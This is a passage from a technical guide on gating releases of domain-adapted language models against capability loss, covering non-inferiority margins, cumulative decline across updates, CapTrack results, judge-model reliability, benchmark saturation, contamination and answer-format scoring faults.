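Kübler and colleagues left out the hard mathematics benchmark for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model because even the original model scored close to zero. The scoring program did not match the format of its answers. If a team had kept this benchmark in a non-inferiority gate, almost any adapted model would have passed, since the original had almost no correct answers to lose. Scoring faults can change results greatly. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting answers from the same responses, one model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

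A team can check a gate's sensitivity by running a much smaller model from the same family through it, much as drug researchers can check a trial's sensitivity by including a placebo group. If a model known to be worse also passes, the test is too easy, too hard, too small or faulty.

### Pass, fail and undecided

Subtracting the 1.645 term from the observed loss instead of adding it gives a lower limit. A model passes if the upper limit is below the margin and fails if the lower limit is above it. If the margin lies between the two limits, the result is undecided. The table uses a two-point margin and a 10% flip rate.

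| Benchmark | Observed loss | Lower to upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 1.0 points | 0.5 to 1.5 | Pass |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.0 points | 2.5 to 3.5 | Fail |
| IFEval | 0 points | −2.2 to 2.2 | Undecided |
| GPQA Diamond | 3.0 points | −0.7 to 6.7 | Undecided |

Once a model passes, this test no longer blocks its release, though other tests may. The team should still record the observed loss and both limits, because a model can pass even if it is slightly worse.

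A failure should block the release and start a search for the cause. Adding test items is unlikely to change the result, so the team has to repair the test setup or change the training. It should also count its attempts, because one may pass by chance. If it trains ten checkpoints that have each lost exactly as much as the margin allows, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

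If the result is undecided, the team should hold the release and gather more evidence. On IFEval, the team would need about 1,000 more prompts of the same kind to reach the 1,550 in the earlier table. It should fix the number of added prompts in advance, because testing after every small batch and stopping at the first pass makes a false pass more likely. If no more items are available, the team can follow Singh's advice to report the loss and its interval without claiming the model has passed. Someone with the authority to accept the risk might still release the model for a use where mistakes would do little harm.

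Undecided results are likely to be common. Singh found neither a significant difference nor proof that the difference was less than two points in 69% of the 1,398 comparisons involving older compressed models and 78% of the 309 involving newer ones. The newer methods disturbed the models less, but the tests were still usually too small to prove that the difference was under two points.

### Choosing the margin

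A fixed threshold such as "no more than 5% worse" is ambiguous. From a score of 40%, it could allow a drop of five percentage points, to 35%, or a drop of 5% of the score, to 38%. Applying the threshold to the observed score also ignores noise. At a flip rate of 10% on GPQA Diamond, a rule against observed drops of more than two points would block a model with no true loss about one time in five. It would pass a model with a true loss of four points about as often.

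Comparing the upper limit with the threshold accounts for noise, but how serious a five-point loss is still depends on the starting accuracy. A fall from 95% to 90% doubles the number of wrong answers, whereas a fall from 50% to 45% increases it by a tenth.

A threshold relative to the original score makes this worse. A tolerance of 5% of the score allows a loss of 4.75 points at 95% but only 1.5 points at 30%, so it is loosest where users have most reason to trust the model. It also doesn't account for guessing at low scores. On a test with four options per question, a model that scores 30% is only five points above chance, so losing 1.5 points removes almost a third of its advantage. The EMA draft makes a similar objection to margins defined as a fraction of the established drug's benefit, since a large loss of benefit isn't acceptable just because the drug works very well.

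Margins in medicine are based on the harm that a loss would do. The FDA gives the example of reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. In earlier trials, the established drug, streptokinase, had reduced the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, or at least 2.1 after allowing for uncertainty. The FDA required any new drug of this kind to keep at least half of that 2.1-point benefit. The reteplase trial therefore had to rule out an increase in the death rate of 1.05 percentage points, or about one extra death per 95 patients. It did, and the FDA approved the drug.

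A law firm could reason the same way about an assistant that does 10,000 interest calculations a month. A two-point loss would add 200 wrong results a month. If lawyers catch nine in ten, 20 more mistakes would reach clients. If the firm can accept only five more, the margin can be at most 0.5 points. This calculation works only if the test problems resemble the firm's own. The margin can be wider for skills that matter less to clients.

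At a flip rate of 10%, testing against a margin of 0.5 points takes almost 25,000 items, twice as many as MMLU-Pro has. Singh would let a team that can't get enough items widen the margin, provided that it reports the margin it used. The EMA draft says that researchers shouldn't choose a margin because it is achievable, and asks them to admit that they can't show what they wanted to. For a gate, the EMA's position is safer, since a wider margin would allow losses that the firm has already judged too harmful. Instead of widening the margin, the firm could have its lawyers check more of the calculations.

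Expected gains in the domain are also a poor reason to widen the margin. The FDA accepts a wider margin if a drug has been shown to have another important advantage, such as better safety, but the EMA draft rules out widening it at the planning stage for advantages that are only assumed. The legal model's improvement at legal work is only an assumption until the team tests it. The team can measure the gain and the general losses separately, then weigh them when deciding whether to release the model.

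People are most tempted to change a margin after a near miss. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used a margin of three points, or about 16 of 542 programming tasks, to test 4-bit versions of coding models. After correction for multiple tests, two sizes had p-values of 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05. A slightly wider margin would probably have turned both into passes. Because a change like this can reverse a result, the EMA draft strongly discourages changing a margin once the results are in. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original and found that none had a numerical margin stated in advance.

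### Small losses over successive updates

If a company retrains its model every month, the model can pass every gate while small losses add up to a large one. Suppose each update lowers the MMLU-Pro score by one point, 10% of answers flip, and the team compares each new model with the previous one at a two-point margin. Each update then has about a 97% chance of passing. The chance that ten updates in a row pass is roughly 70%, and after those ten updates the model will have lost ten points.

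Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for software that classifies patients as ill or healthy. They measured the share of ill patients the software detected and the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than five points and at least one improved.

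In one simulation, each new version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with every update. Every two updates therefore left the software 1.25 points worse on both. A policy that compared each version only with the last approved one consistently let the software decline until it was significantly worse than the first version on both measures.

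Comparing updates only with the first version can also fail. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. By the time the decline began, the first version was so much worse than the later ones that this policy worked no better than approving everything. Policies that compared each update with all previously approved versions controlled the decline in both simulations. However, because they set stricter significance levels, they led to lower average performance in the second simulation than comparing updates only with the latest version.

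For a language model, a practical compromise is to compare every update with both the current model and a fixed early model, usually the original before any domain training. The margin for the early model then limits the total loss. In the monthly example, the second update would bring the total loss to two points and pass the comparison with the original only about 5% of the time. If a later version becomes much better at something users rely on, the team can add it as another fixed reference so later updates can't gradually undo the improvement.

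The test questions also need renewing, because a team that uses the same ones every month will gradually favor models that happen to do well on them. Feng and colleagues tested updates only on newly collected data. Whenever the team adds questions, it has to run the early model on them too, so it must keep that model's weights and software that can run it.

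## Which capabilities a test suite has to cover

A gate protects only the capabilities it tests. The 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data, described earlier, would have passed gates on MMLU-Pro and IFEval despite losing 16.4% on tests in other languages. The training brought little in return, as every version of this model that Thede and colleagues trained on legal data scored within 0.8% of the original on LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks.

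Researchers found capability loss using CapTrack, a suite of 28 existing benchmarks sorted by capability. They also reviewed 13 earlier studies of forgetting, none of which had tested how well models use tools, keep following instructions over several turns of conversation, work with long documents or cite sources.

### The three groups in CapTrack

CapTrack's first group covers what a model can do when prompted well. The second covers what it does by default, such as how much it writes when the prompt doesn't specify a length. The third covers how reliably it carries out instructions. After training, a contracts assistant might still be able to explain the law on a clause, but include less of it unprompted than before and cite the wrong source when a lawyer asks for one. A multiple-choice test of legal knowledge would miss both changes.

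| Group | Capability | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Knowledge, mathematics, code | MMLU-Pro, PopQA, GSM8K, LiveMathBench, HumanEval, MBPP |
| | Reasoning | MATH, SuperGPQA |
| | Using a supplied text, avoiding false claims | HotpotQA, BoolQ, RAGTruth, TruthfulQA |
| | Coping with new wording and topics | Rephrased MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, WinoGrande, HellaSwag |
| | Other languages | MGSM, XTREME |
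| What it does by default | Willingness to answer | GSM8K, HarmBench, cut-off RULER prompts |
| | Completeness | RAGTruth, ELI5 |
| | Length and layout | MT-Bench (first turn), OASST1 |
| How reliably it carries out instructions | Following instructions | IFEval, FollowBench |
| | Requested format | MMLU-Pro and GSM8K with answers in JSON |
| | Using tools | BFCL, MNMS |
| | Several turns of conversation | MT-Bench (second turn), StructFlowBench |
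| | Long documents | RULER, LongBench-V2 |
| | Citing sources | HotpotQA, QASPER |

Thede and colleagues adapted seven models from three families: Qwen 3 (4, 14 and 80 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion). They trained each model on legal data and, separately, on medical data. Supervised fine-tuning used 60,000 examples, half from the target field, and direct preference optimization (DPO) used 126,000 preference pairs, 40% from the target field. They also tested supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO.

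The suite has about 19,300 items, with no more than 1,000 different items from any one benchmark. The benchmark counts add up to only 14,541, probably because the larger figure includes rephrased and reformatted versions of the same items.

Each result is a percentage change from the original model's score, averaged over three evaluation runs with different seeds. Since the models ran at temperature zero, those runs could differ only slightly, and they don't measure variation between training runs. A pattern that recurs across several models is therefore better evidence than any single figure.

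### What changed most and least

The table shows average changes for each family after supervised fine-tuning on legal data.

| Capability | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, mathematics, code | −4.3% | −11.3% | Stable |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Completeness | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Answering cut-off prompts | −17.5% | −54.9% | Stable |
| Length | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
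| Use of lists, tables and emojis | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

Models lost the most ability in other languages. Llama models lost up to 29.4% after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO caused losses of about 9%. Gemma models, which changed a lot in other respects, lost almost none of this ability. A team therefore can't predict how one capability or model family will change from the results for another.

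CapTrack tests languages with mathematics problems in ten of them and questions about short passages in six. Neither set includes Portuguese, Italian or Korean, so a team with Portuguese-speaking customers has to add its own Portuguese test. Each test has 500 items, which leaves only about 50 mathematics problems per language, too few to show which language has declined unless the decline is severe. The risk of losing a language also depends on the amount of training. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that small models fine-tuned on large datasets were the most likely to lose languages missing from the data.

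Performance in multi-turn conversations also fell, by 16.6% for Llama models and 10.2% for Gemma models, mostly because they dropped instructions or commitments from earlier in the conversation. Tool use declined less, by 7.2% for Llama after supervised fine-tuning and 5.3% for Qwen after DPO. The losses were mainly on MNMS, where a task takes several tool calls. Scores on BFCL, which has simpler tasks, stayed fairly steady, so a team that tested only single calls would have missed most of the decline in tool use.

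Citation quality fell in every family, by 4.6% to 8.2%. The models still cited sources in the right format, but the sources supported the answers less often. A program that checks only the format of citations would not detect this decline. Citation quality fell more in smaller models, which was the clearest effect of model size in the study.

Performance on long documents declined the least. On tests with up to about 125,000 tokens, only Gemma got worse, and only slightly. The models also kept most of their ability to answer questions from a supplied text and to avoid unsupported claims.

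### Training methods and attempted remedies

Supervised fine-tuning did much more damage than DPO. To check that the data weren't responsible, Thede and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same number of examples, share of legal material, learning rate and batch size. Supervised fine-tuning lowered performance by 12.66% on average across the suite, and DPO by about 2.7%.

The difference fits the way the two methods work. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every word in the example responses, however unlike the model's own writing they are. For each pair of responses, DPO instead minimizes

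loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p_better / p⁰_better) − ln(p_worse / p⁰_worse)]),

where p is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, p⁰ is the original model's probability, β is a constant (0.1 in this study) and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss depends only on how far the model has moved from the original in favor of the better response. Once that shift is large, the loss is close to zero and the pair hardly affects the weights any more.

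Models may learn less from DPO than from supervised fine-tuning, so DPO can't always replace it. On LegalBench, DPO did better for five of the seven models. But supervised fine-tuning did better for all seven on a medical test of whether they can tell if a passage describes a cause or a mere correlation. When Thede and colleagues applied DPO after supervised fine-tuning, it often restored part of what the models had lost in the first stage. Llama's loss in following instructions shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%.

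A common remedy for forgetting is to mix general material into the training data. Thede and colleagues tested this on the three medium-sized models by replacing the legal data with the same amount of Tulu 3, a public collection of general instructions and preferences. Forgetting did not decrease overall. The models handled rephrased questions better and omitted less from their answers, but did slightly worse at mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. Removing the general half of the legal mixture also had mixed effects. The legal content therefore seems to matter less than other properties of the examples, such as their length, style and format, although the study didn't vary these separately.

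LoRA reduced forgetting, but the model also learned less law. Raising the rank r, and so the number of trainable weights, improved legal performance and increased forgetting. Merging the original and adapted weights led to the same trade-off with each of the several merging formulas Thede and colleagues used. Harmon and colleagues had also found merging unreliable. A team that uses LoRA or merging can choose how to balance domain performance against general capabilities, but it still has to test both.

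### Which changes are losses

Some negative numbers in CapTrack are not regressions. For example, a model that uses fewer emojis after legal training scores lower on layout, but this change is unlikely to matter to most law firms.

Shorter answers are harder to dismiss because they can be a sign of other damage. Across the adapted models, answer length tended to fall together with use of formatting and performance in multi-turn conversations. Completeness also fell sharply in the two families whose answers had become much shorter. More evidence comes from the medical models, whose answers to patients' questions were compared blind with those of the original models by a judge model. After supervised fine-tuning, the adapted model won only 9% to 42% of the comparisons, depending on the model. The training data included flashcards and classification tasks, which have short answers, so the models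 may have learned to give patients short answers too. The judge may have favored long answers, but a team that saw such a result should still have people read the answers before releasing the model.

The largest figure in the table, Gemma's 54.9% fall on cut-off prompts, may not be a loss at all. Thede and colleagues removed the last 100 tokens from long prompts that end in a question, so the question was missing, and measured how often the model tried to respond instead of refusing. A sensible assistant would say that the question seems to be missing, and a judge model could easily count that as a refusal. A model that guessed the question and answered it would get full credit. InsufficiencyBench, a later benchmark by members of the same laboratory, tests whether a model notices that a legal query lacks essential facts and asks for them, or quietly assumes them, according to the Thomson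 Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab's *Publications*. That distinction is more useful than willingness to respond, and a team should read a sample of responses before treating a change in willingness as good or bad.

### Averages of unlike percentages

CapTrack reports changes as percentages of the original score, so the same loss looks larger in a weaker model. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that this makes models with high initial scores look more stable, which may explain part of the difference between the families. The smallest Gemma model's score on the medical test of cause and correlation rose by 350% because it started very low.

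Whether a measure counts successes or errors also affects how large a loss looks. CapTrack reports the share of claims that are supported, not the share that are made up. If the share of made-up claims doubles from 5% to 10%, the supported share falls from 95% to 90%, a relative loss of 5.3%. The small losses on this capability might therefore matter more than they appear to.

Averaging such figures produces a number with no clear meaning. If ten abilities each fell by 3% and two measures of style fell by 40%, the average loss would be 9.2%, mostly because of the style measures. The 12.66% average for supervised fine-tuning is likewise good evidence that it changed the models more than DPO did, but doesn't show how much ability they lost. Thede and colleagues warn against a single average, and found that results for the three groups differed significantly from it.

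To use these results in a gate, a team should convert each one back to points and items. The legal Qwen model's score in other languages fell by 16.4%, which is 13 points if the original model scored 80% and eight points if it scored 50%. Either drop would be well outside the noise on 1,000 items. The same model's score on MMLU-Pro rose by 0.4%, or about three questions in 1,000. At a flip rate of 10%, a rise that small is still compatible with a true loss of one point.

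### How far judge models affect the results

Judge models produce 14 of CapTrack's 52 measures, including completeness and performance over several turns. Thede and colleagues gave the judge narrow tasks, such as deciding whether a response supports one particular statement, and had a program add up the verdicts. They chose GPT-4o-mini as the judge after comparing ten models on 100 responses per benchmark, because it agreed well with more expensive models.

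When the losses were recalculated with several other judges, the results had an average standard deviation of 1.1 points between judges. Llama's 14.1% loss of completeness would therefore remain with a different judge, but Qwen's 0.9% loss could easily disappear. CapTrack classes a loss of 1% to 5% as "minor", but for measures scored by a judge, the lower end of that range is within the disagreement between judges.

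Agreement between judge models doesn't show that they are right, since models with similar training can share a bias. The researchers inspected some verdicts by hand to improve the judge's instructions, but reported no systematic comparison with human ratings. A team that wants to block releases based on a judge's scores should first have its own experts score a few hundred responses and check whether the judge agrees with them.

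### Whether a tuned recipe loses less

Thede and colleagues used nearly the same training settings for every model and didn't tune those settings to prevent capability losses. This makes the comparison fair, but a company would normally adjust its data and settings when it saw such losses.

*Thomson* (2026) describes such an effort at the same company. Over three months, Chen, Parker and colleagues adapted a Qwen 3.5 model with 397 billion weights to law, tax and journalism, running CapTrack throughout training to catch losses. Training included further pretraining, DPO and reinforcement learning, and the final run cost less than $450,000. The table also includes Snowdon, a version of the same Qwen model that went through only the training stage that changes its values.

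| Tests | Original Qwen | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal work | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| Other languages | 77.6 | 74.2 | 78.4 |
| Following instructions | 85.6 | 87.3 | 91.4 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 95.5 | 94.0 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |

Thomson gained five points on legal work without losing performance in other languages. Its project and the CapTrack study used different original models, data and methods, so comparing them doesn't show which change helped. It does show that legal training doesn't have to weaken a model's other languages, and that a team that tests and adjusts during training won't necessarily see the losses reported in the CapTrack study.

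Coding fell by four points, robustness by more than six and factuality by 2.5, although *Thomson* reports forgetting only in coding and describes it as mild. On CapTrack's scale, the falls in coding and robustness would count as moderate, since each was between 9% and 10% of the original score. Three of the four points in coding had already been lost in Snowdon, which had no legal training. If the team had tested only the finished model, it might have blamed the legal data.

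The rise in the long-document score is suspicious. The original Qwen scored 53.0%, while a much smaller Qwen model scored 73.8% on the same tests. Snowdon scored 74.6%, although its training was meant to leave general abilities unchanged. A fault in running or scoring the original model is a more likely explanation than a real improvement of 22 points. The long-document result also accounts for most of the reported general gain, since Thomson's average over nine general domains rose by 3.2 points with long documents included and only 0.9 without them.

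Chen and colleagues used CapTrack to steer training and a second, largely different set of tests for the final results, which any team can do. Once a team has adjusted its data several times to raise its score on a benchmark, a good score on that benchmark is no longer independent evidence. Where a benchmark appeared in both sets, the version used during training contained only 10% to 15% of the items.

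### Relevance and number of items

A benchmark is suitable for a gate if a drop in its score would matter to users. General tests can be a poor guide to how well a model does the work users need. ContractScrub, a benchmark of the final check that lawyers give a contract, contains 3,014 tasks such as finding broken cross-references. The Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab reports that only one of nine strong models found more than 75% of the errors on average, even though the models did well on general tests of the skills involved. If lawyers use a model for this work, a long-document or reasoning test can't replace a test of the task itself.

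The benchmark also needs enough items to detect a loss as small as the margin. At a flip rate of 10%, a two-point margin takes about 1,550 items, and no benchmark in CapTrack has more than 1,000. MT-Bench has 80 conversations, so it can reliably detect only losses of about nine points or more. CapTrack is small enough to run at every checkpoint, which makes it useful for spotting problems. For the release decision, the team should run the full versions of the benchmarks that decision depends on. MMLU-Pro, HellaSwag and SuperGPQA each have at least 10,000 items, and the full MGSM has 2,750, though these are translations of the same 250 problems.

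Thede and colleagues shortened the benchmarks with Scales++, a method that chooses items representing different mental demands. On a public leaderboard, a selection of 0.5% of the items predicted models' full scores with an average error of 2.9%, which is accurate enough to rank models roughly. Some of the error cancels when an original and an adapted model answer the same items, but a team would have to check how much before using such a selection with a two-point margin.

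### Room to fall

A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are too close together, near its ceiling, to distinguish the models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Saturation tended to be lower in benchmarks with larger test sets and modestly higher in older ones. Keeping the test items secret made no visible difference, but the items were secret in only four of the benchmarks.

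They measured saturation with the index

index = exp(−(gap/standard error)²),

where the gap is the difference between the best and the fifth-best score. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92.

The count of 29 saturated benchmarks depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they treated each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its real number of items. For MATH-500, that is 22 instead of 500. With all 500 items, its index would be about 0.14, which they class as low. When they used the full item counts for every benchmark, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, but the ranking hardly changed. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy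 than the number of saturated benchmarks.

A benchmark that the best models have saturated can still be useful for regression testing. A model that scores 98% on MATH-500 answers 490 problems correctly, so the benchmark can still show a decline. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly argues that a saturated benchmark can serve as a coarse filter. In the CapTrack study, GSM8K, HumanEval and other old tests of mathematics and code showed clear losses in the Llama and Gemma models, years after the strongest models had mastered those tests.

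Most of these items are very easy for a strong model, so moderate damage may not change its answers. The Qwen models' scores on the same tests barely changed, either because the models kept their skills or because the problems may have been too easy to reveal any damage. The coding results in Thomson raise the same question. The tests used during training included the short exercises of HumanEval and MBPP, while the reported loss was on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which involve repairing software and working at a command line.

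Comparing how models solved easy items can provide more information than their scores alone. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used a judge model to compare pairs of correct solutions by different models, and a formula to predict from its verdicts how the models would do on harder problems. The predictions had 5.3 times less error than a baseline that used only the saturated scores. However, the method failed in some periods and underestimated the first reasoning models, which solved problems in a new way. Fine-tuning can also change how a model writes out its solutions, so the method's results can justify examining a model more closely but not blocking it.

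A test can also be too hard to reveal a regression. If a small model scores 5% on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, it has only 125 correct answers to lose, and some of those will be lucky guesses. As a rule of thumb, the original model should score between 50% and 90% on a benchmark used as a gate. The right benchmark therefore depends on the model, and GSM8K may still be hard enough for a model with 8 billion weights when a much larger one needs a harder test.

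### What has replaced the saturated benchmarks

By 2026 several familiar tests had become too easy for the strongest models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report scores on MMLU or MATH-500, and that developers now favor GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and the ARC-AGI puzzles. Akhtar and colleagues found low saturation on Humanity's Last Exam, but *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) lists it with GSM8K and SimpleQA (a test of short factual answers) among the tests on which the best models are approaching the ceiling.

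Akhtar and colleagues report that OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, because some of its tests reject correct solutions and scores increasingly reflect what models saw in training. Chen and colleagues instead used SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.1 for coding. They added the 2025 and 2026 AIME contests for mathematics, MMMLU (a translated version of MMLU) for languages, and Tau2, in which a model has to use tools while it talks to a customer.

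A harder benchmark isn't always a better regression test, because many of the new ones are small. Two years of AIME contain only 60 problems. If 10% of answers change between correct and incorrect after adaptation, a test of that size can reliably detect only losses of about ten points or more.

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes automatically giving a benchmark less weight once it stops separating the best models. This makes sense for choosing a model to buy, but in a regression suite it could remove a test just when everyone has come to rely on the skill it measures. If every good model can add up an invoice, the test doesn't help buyers choose between them, but an adapted model that has lost the skill should still fail it.

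### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. Contamination of the original model does limited harm to a regression test, because the adapted model starts with the same memorized answers. But further training may erase some of those answers, lowering the score even though the skill is intact. CapTrack's rephrased versions of MMLU-Pro and GSM8K can help detect this. If a model gets worse on the published wording but not on the new wording, it has probably lost memorized text.

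Contamination of the adaptation data with test items is dangerous because it can hide lost capabilities. Suppose a team adds a public collection of mathematics problems to its legal data to protect the model's arithmetic, and the collection contains items from GSM8K. The adapted model can then pass the GSM8K test by reproducing memorized answers, even if its arithmetic has worsened. Before training, the team should search its data for long runs of words shared with the test items. This search won't catch translations or paraphrases, so it also helps to keep a private set of problems that are never used for training.

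Another solution is to replace the items regularly. LiveBench, a general benchmark, adds new questions every month. For factual knowledge, the program behind *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* can generate a new set of questions about different people and things within a few hours.

### Overlap between tests

Running two tests that measure the same thing doubles the work and adds a second chance of a false alarm. Thede and colleagues checked for overlap by correlating the changes in each pair of capabilities across their adapted models. The correlation was below 0.3 in absolute value for 67% of pairs and high for only 5%.

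A low correlation between tests is encouraging, but it may mean either that they measure different things or that they measure the same thing with too much noise for the connection to show. The study had 42 combinations of model, field and training method, too few to reliably distinguish a correlation below about 0.3 from zero. A team should drop a test for overlap only if its scores have moved together with another test's across many adapted models, and should keep the larger of the two. Overlap is easier to spot when tests share items. CapTrack uses GSM8K to test arithmetic, rewording, format and willingness to answer, so one fault in the program that reads the answers could appear as four separate losses.

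### Demonstrated sensitivity

Before a benchmark can block releases, the team should confirm that it detects a real loss. The team can run a much smaller model through the suite, and it can also deliberately damage a copy of the original model, for example by training it far too long on a few hundred short English memos. The suite should show that the damaged copy gives shorter answers and performs worse in other languages. If a benchmark's score doesn't change, either the capability is very robust or the benchmark doesn't detect the damage. Reading a few dozen of the copy's responses will usually show which.

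Each test has to be sensitive to the kind of damage it is meant to detect. In the CapTrack study, BFCL missed most of the tool-use problems because the failures occurred in longer tasks.

### What to gate on, watch and drop

The table applies these criteria to a company that adapts an open model for professional work. A watched test can prompt an investigation but can't block a release by itself. Refusals of harmful requests need a separate release gate.

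| Capability | Gate on | Watch | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning | Full MMLU-Pro, also by subject | GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam | MMLU, for strong models |
| Mathematics | Full GSM8K if the original scores below 90%, otherwise a large set of harder problems | AIME 2025 and 2026 | MATH-500, for strong models |
| Code, if users program | Tasks from the company's own software | SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified; HumanEval for strong models |
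| Other languages | MGSM or MMMLU in customers' languages, plus real requests | Languages few customers use | An average over all languages as the only score |
| Instructions and format | IFEval with extra prompts, plus the formats that the company's programs read | FollowBench | |
| Tools and conversations | Complete tasks recorded from the product | MNMS, Tau2, MT-Bench | Single tool calls as the only test |
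| Documents and citations | Questions on the company's own documents, with a check that the source supports the answer | RULER, LongBench-V2 | Citation format as the only check |
| Default behaviour | Completeness, measured against lists that experts wrote | Length, layout | |

The company has to build several of the gates itself, because the public tests of conversations, tool use and citations are small or depend on judge models. Collecting 1,500 recorded tasks with reliable scoring takes a lot of effort. Until the company has them, people should review the model's output on these kinds of tasks before release.

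The choice also depends on the product. A model that only sorts English emails into folders doesn't need a gate on Swahili mathematics, even if CapTrack shows a heavy loss there. But the team should keep such tests on the watch list, because the legal Qwen model's losses appeared where a legal team would have had little reason to look.

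## Lost ability and lost instruction following

When an adapted model fails a gate, the score doesn't show what went wrong. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks how long someone in England has to sue over an ordinary contract. The original model correctly gave the letter for six years, but the scoring program marks the adapted model's response wrong. The adapted model may no longer be able to answer correctly, however the question is asked. It may still be able to, but not under the usual prompt, for instance because it comments on the options instead of choosing one. Or it may have written "six years" instead of the letter, which the program can't read.

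A gate should count all three as losses, because none of these responses gives users what the original model gave, unless the scoring program requires a format that the prompt did not specify. In that case the test is faulty, and the team should correct it and rescore both models.

The repair depends on the cause, so the team needs to know whether the model would answer correctly again with better elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it has, through the prompt, the format or further training.

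### Answers the scoring program can't read

A change in answer format alone can cause a large drop in a benchmark score. *CRMA* (2026) trained a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters in five domains, and the model's score on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K appeared to fall from 79.7% to 57.3%. Standard scoring programs look for the final answer after four hash marks, which the adapted model didn't use in any of its 1,319 responses. The program instead took numbers from the middle of the worked solutions, so the 22-point drop doesn't measure lost arithmetic ability.

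Harmon and colleagues read individual responses. When asked who was president of the United States, a model trained on code might give a response followed by a program, with the answer somewhere in the output. When the answer options were numbers, some models trained on programming solutions wrote the number instead of the option's letter. Harmon and colleagues warn that the forgetting they measured in such models depends heavily on how the answer is extracted.

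*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) compared seven fine-tuned code models with their originals on three tasks from Django, a large open-source project. Across 7,539 results, the success rate fell from 52.4% for the originals to 43.1% for the fine-tuned models. Of the lost answers, 47.2% were format or parsing errors and 52.8% were real programming mistakes.

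The worst case was a 7-billion-parameter model trained to repair software as an agent, issuing commands step by step. Its success rate at writing a missing function fell from 52.9% to 5.8%, or from about 190 of 359 functions to 21. In 113 cases that the original model had solved, the test software couldn't run the fine-tuned model's response, typically because the model had wrapped its code in the tags that agents use. Training had tied the model's programming to the agent format: when Shibaev and colleagues gave both models agent software and ten steps, the fine-tuned model solved 24.5% and the original none. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same data still answered in the plain format and improved slightly, from 64.1% to 66.6%.

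Original models produce unreadable answers too. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a pattern-matching program failed to find an answer in 16.1% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's responses on MMLU-Pro, 25.2% on GPQA, and only 2.6% on the older MMLU. If adaptation fixes this fault, it can hide a real loss of ability. Suppose 16% of the original model's answers are unreadable and count as wrong, and half of the rest are right. The model scores 42%. An adapted model with no unreadable answers that scores 45% would appear to have gained three points, even if it gets fewer questions right among those the original answered readably. A team should report the share of unreadable answers for both models beside every score.

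### Short training answers

Unreadable answers are often part of a broader change in how a model responds. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) trained three models with 3 to 4 billion weights on 9,600 questions and answers about new facts from either biomedical articles or engineering documents. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340.

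| Test | Average change | Typical length before | Typical length after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | −44.9 points | 190 words | 20 words |
| Hard reasoning tasks | −36.0 points | 122 words | 54 words |
| Programming | −30.5 points | 46 words | 23 words |
| Mathematics | −28.0 points | 242 words | 42 words |
| MMLU | −0.4 points | no written answer | no written answer |

Shi and colleagues scored MMLU by the probabilities a model assigned to the answer options. These scores barely changed, which suggests that the models could still recognize most of the facts they knew before. A release test based only on these probabilities would have passed a model whose IFEval score had fallen from 71% to 9%, so release tests should have the model write its answers whenever users will ask it to.

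On the reasoning tasks, the share of unreadable answers rose from 6% to 45%, accounting for much of the drop. But the damage went beyond missing labels and word counts. When asked for an all-lowercase letter to a friend about voting, one adapted model wrote a single eight-word sentence that began with a capital. The IFEval pass rate fell by 11 points on instructions about length and by at least 55 points on instructions that required a certain structure or content.

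### Thinking Machines' internal assistant

A company that wants a model to know its documents faces the same conflict. *On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines, October 2025) describes the lab's attempt to resolve it in an assistant for its own staff. The lab started from Qwen3-8B, which had already learned to follow instructions, and measured company knowledge with questions about internal documents.

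| Model | Company knowledge | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents alone | 43% | 45% |
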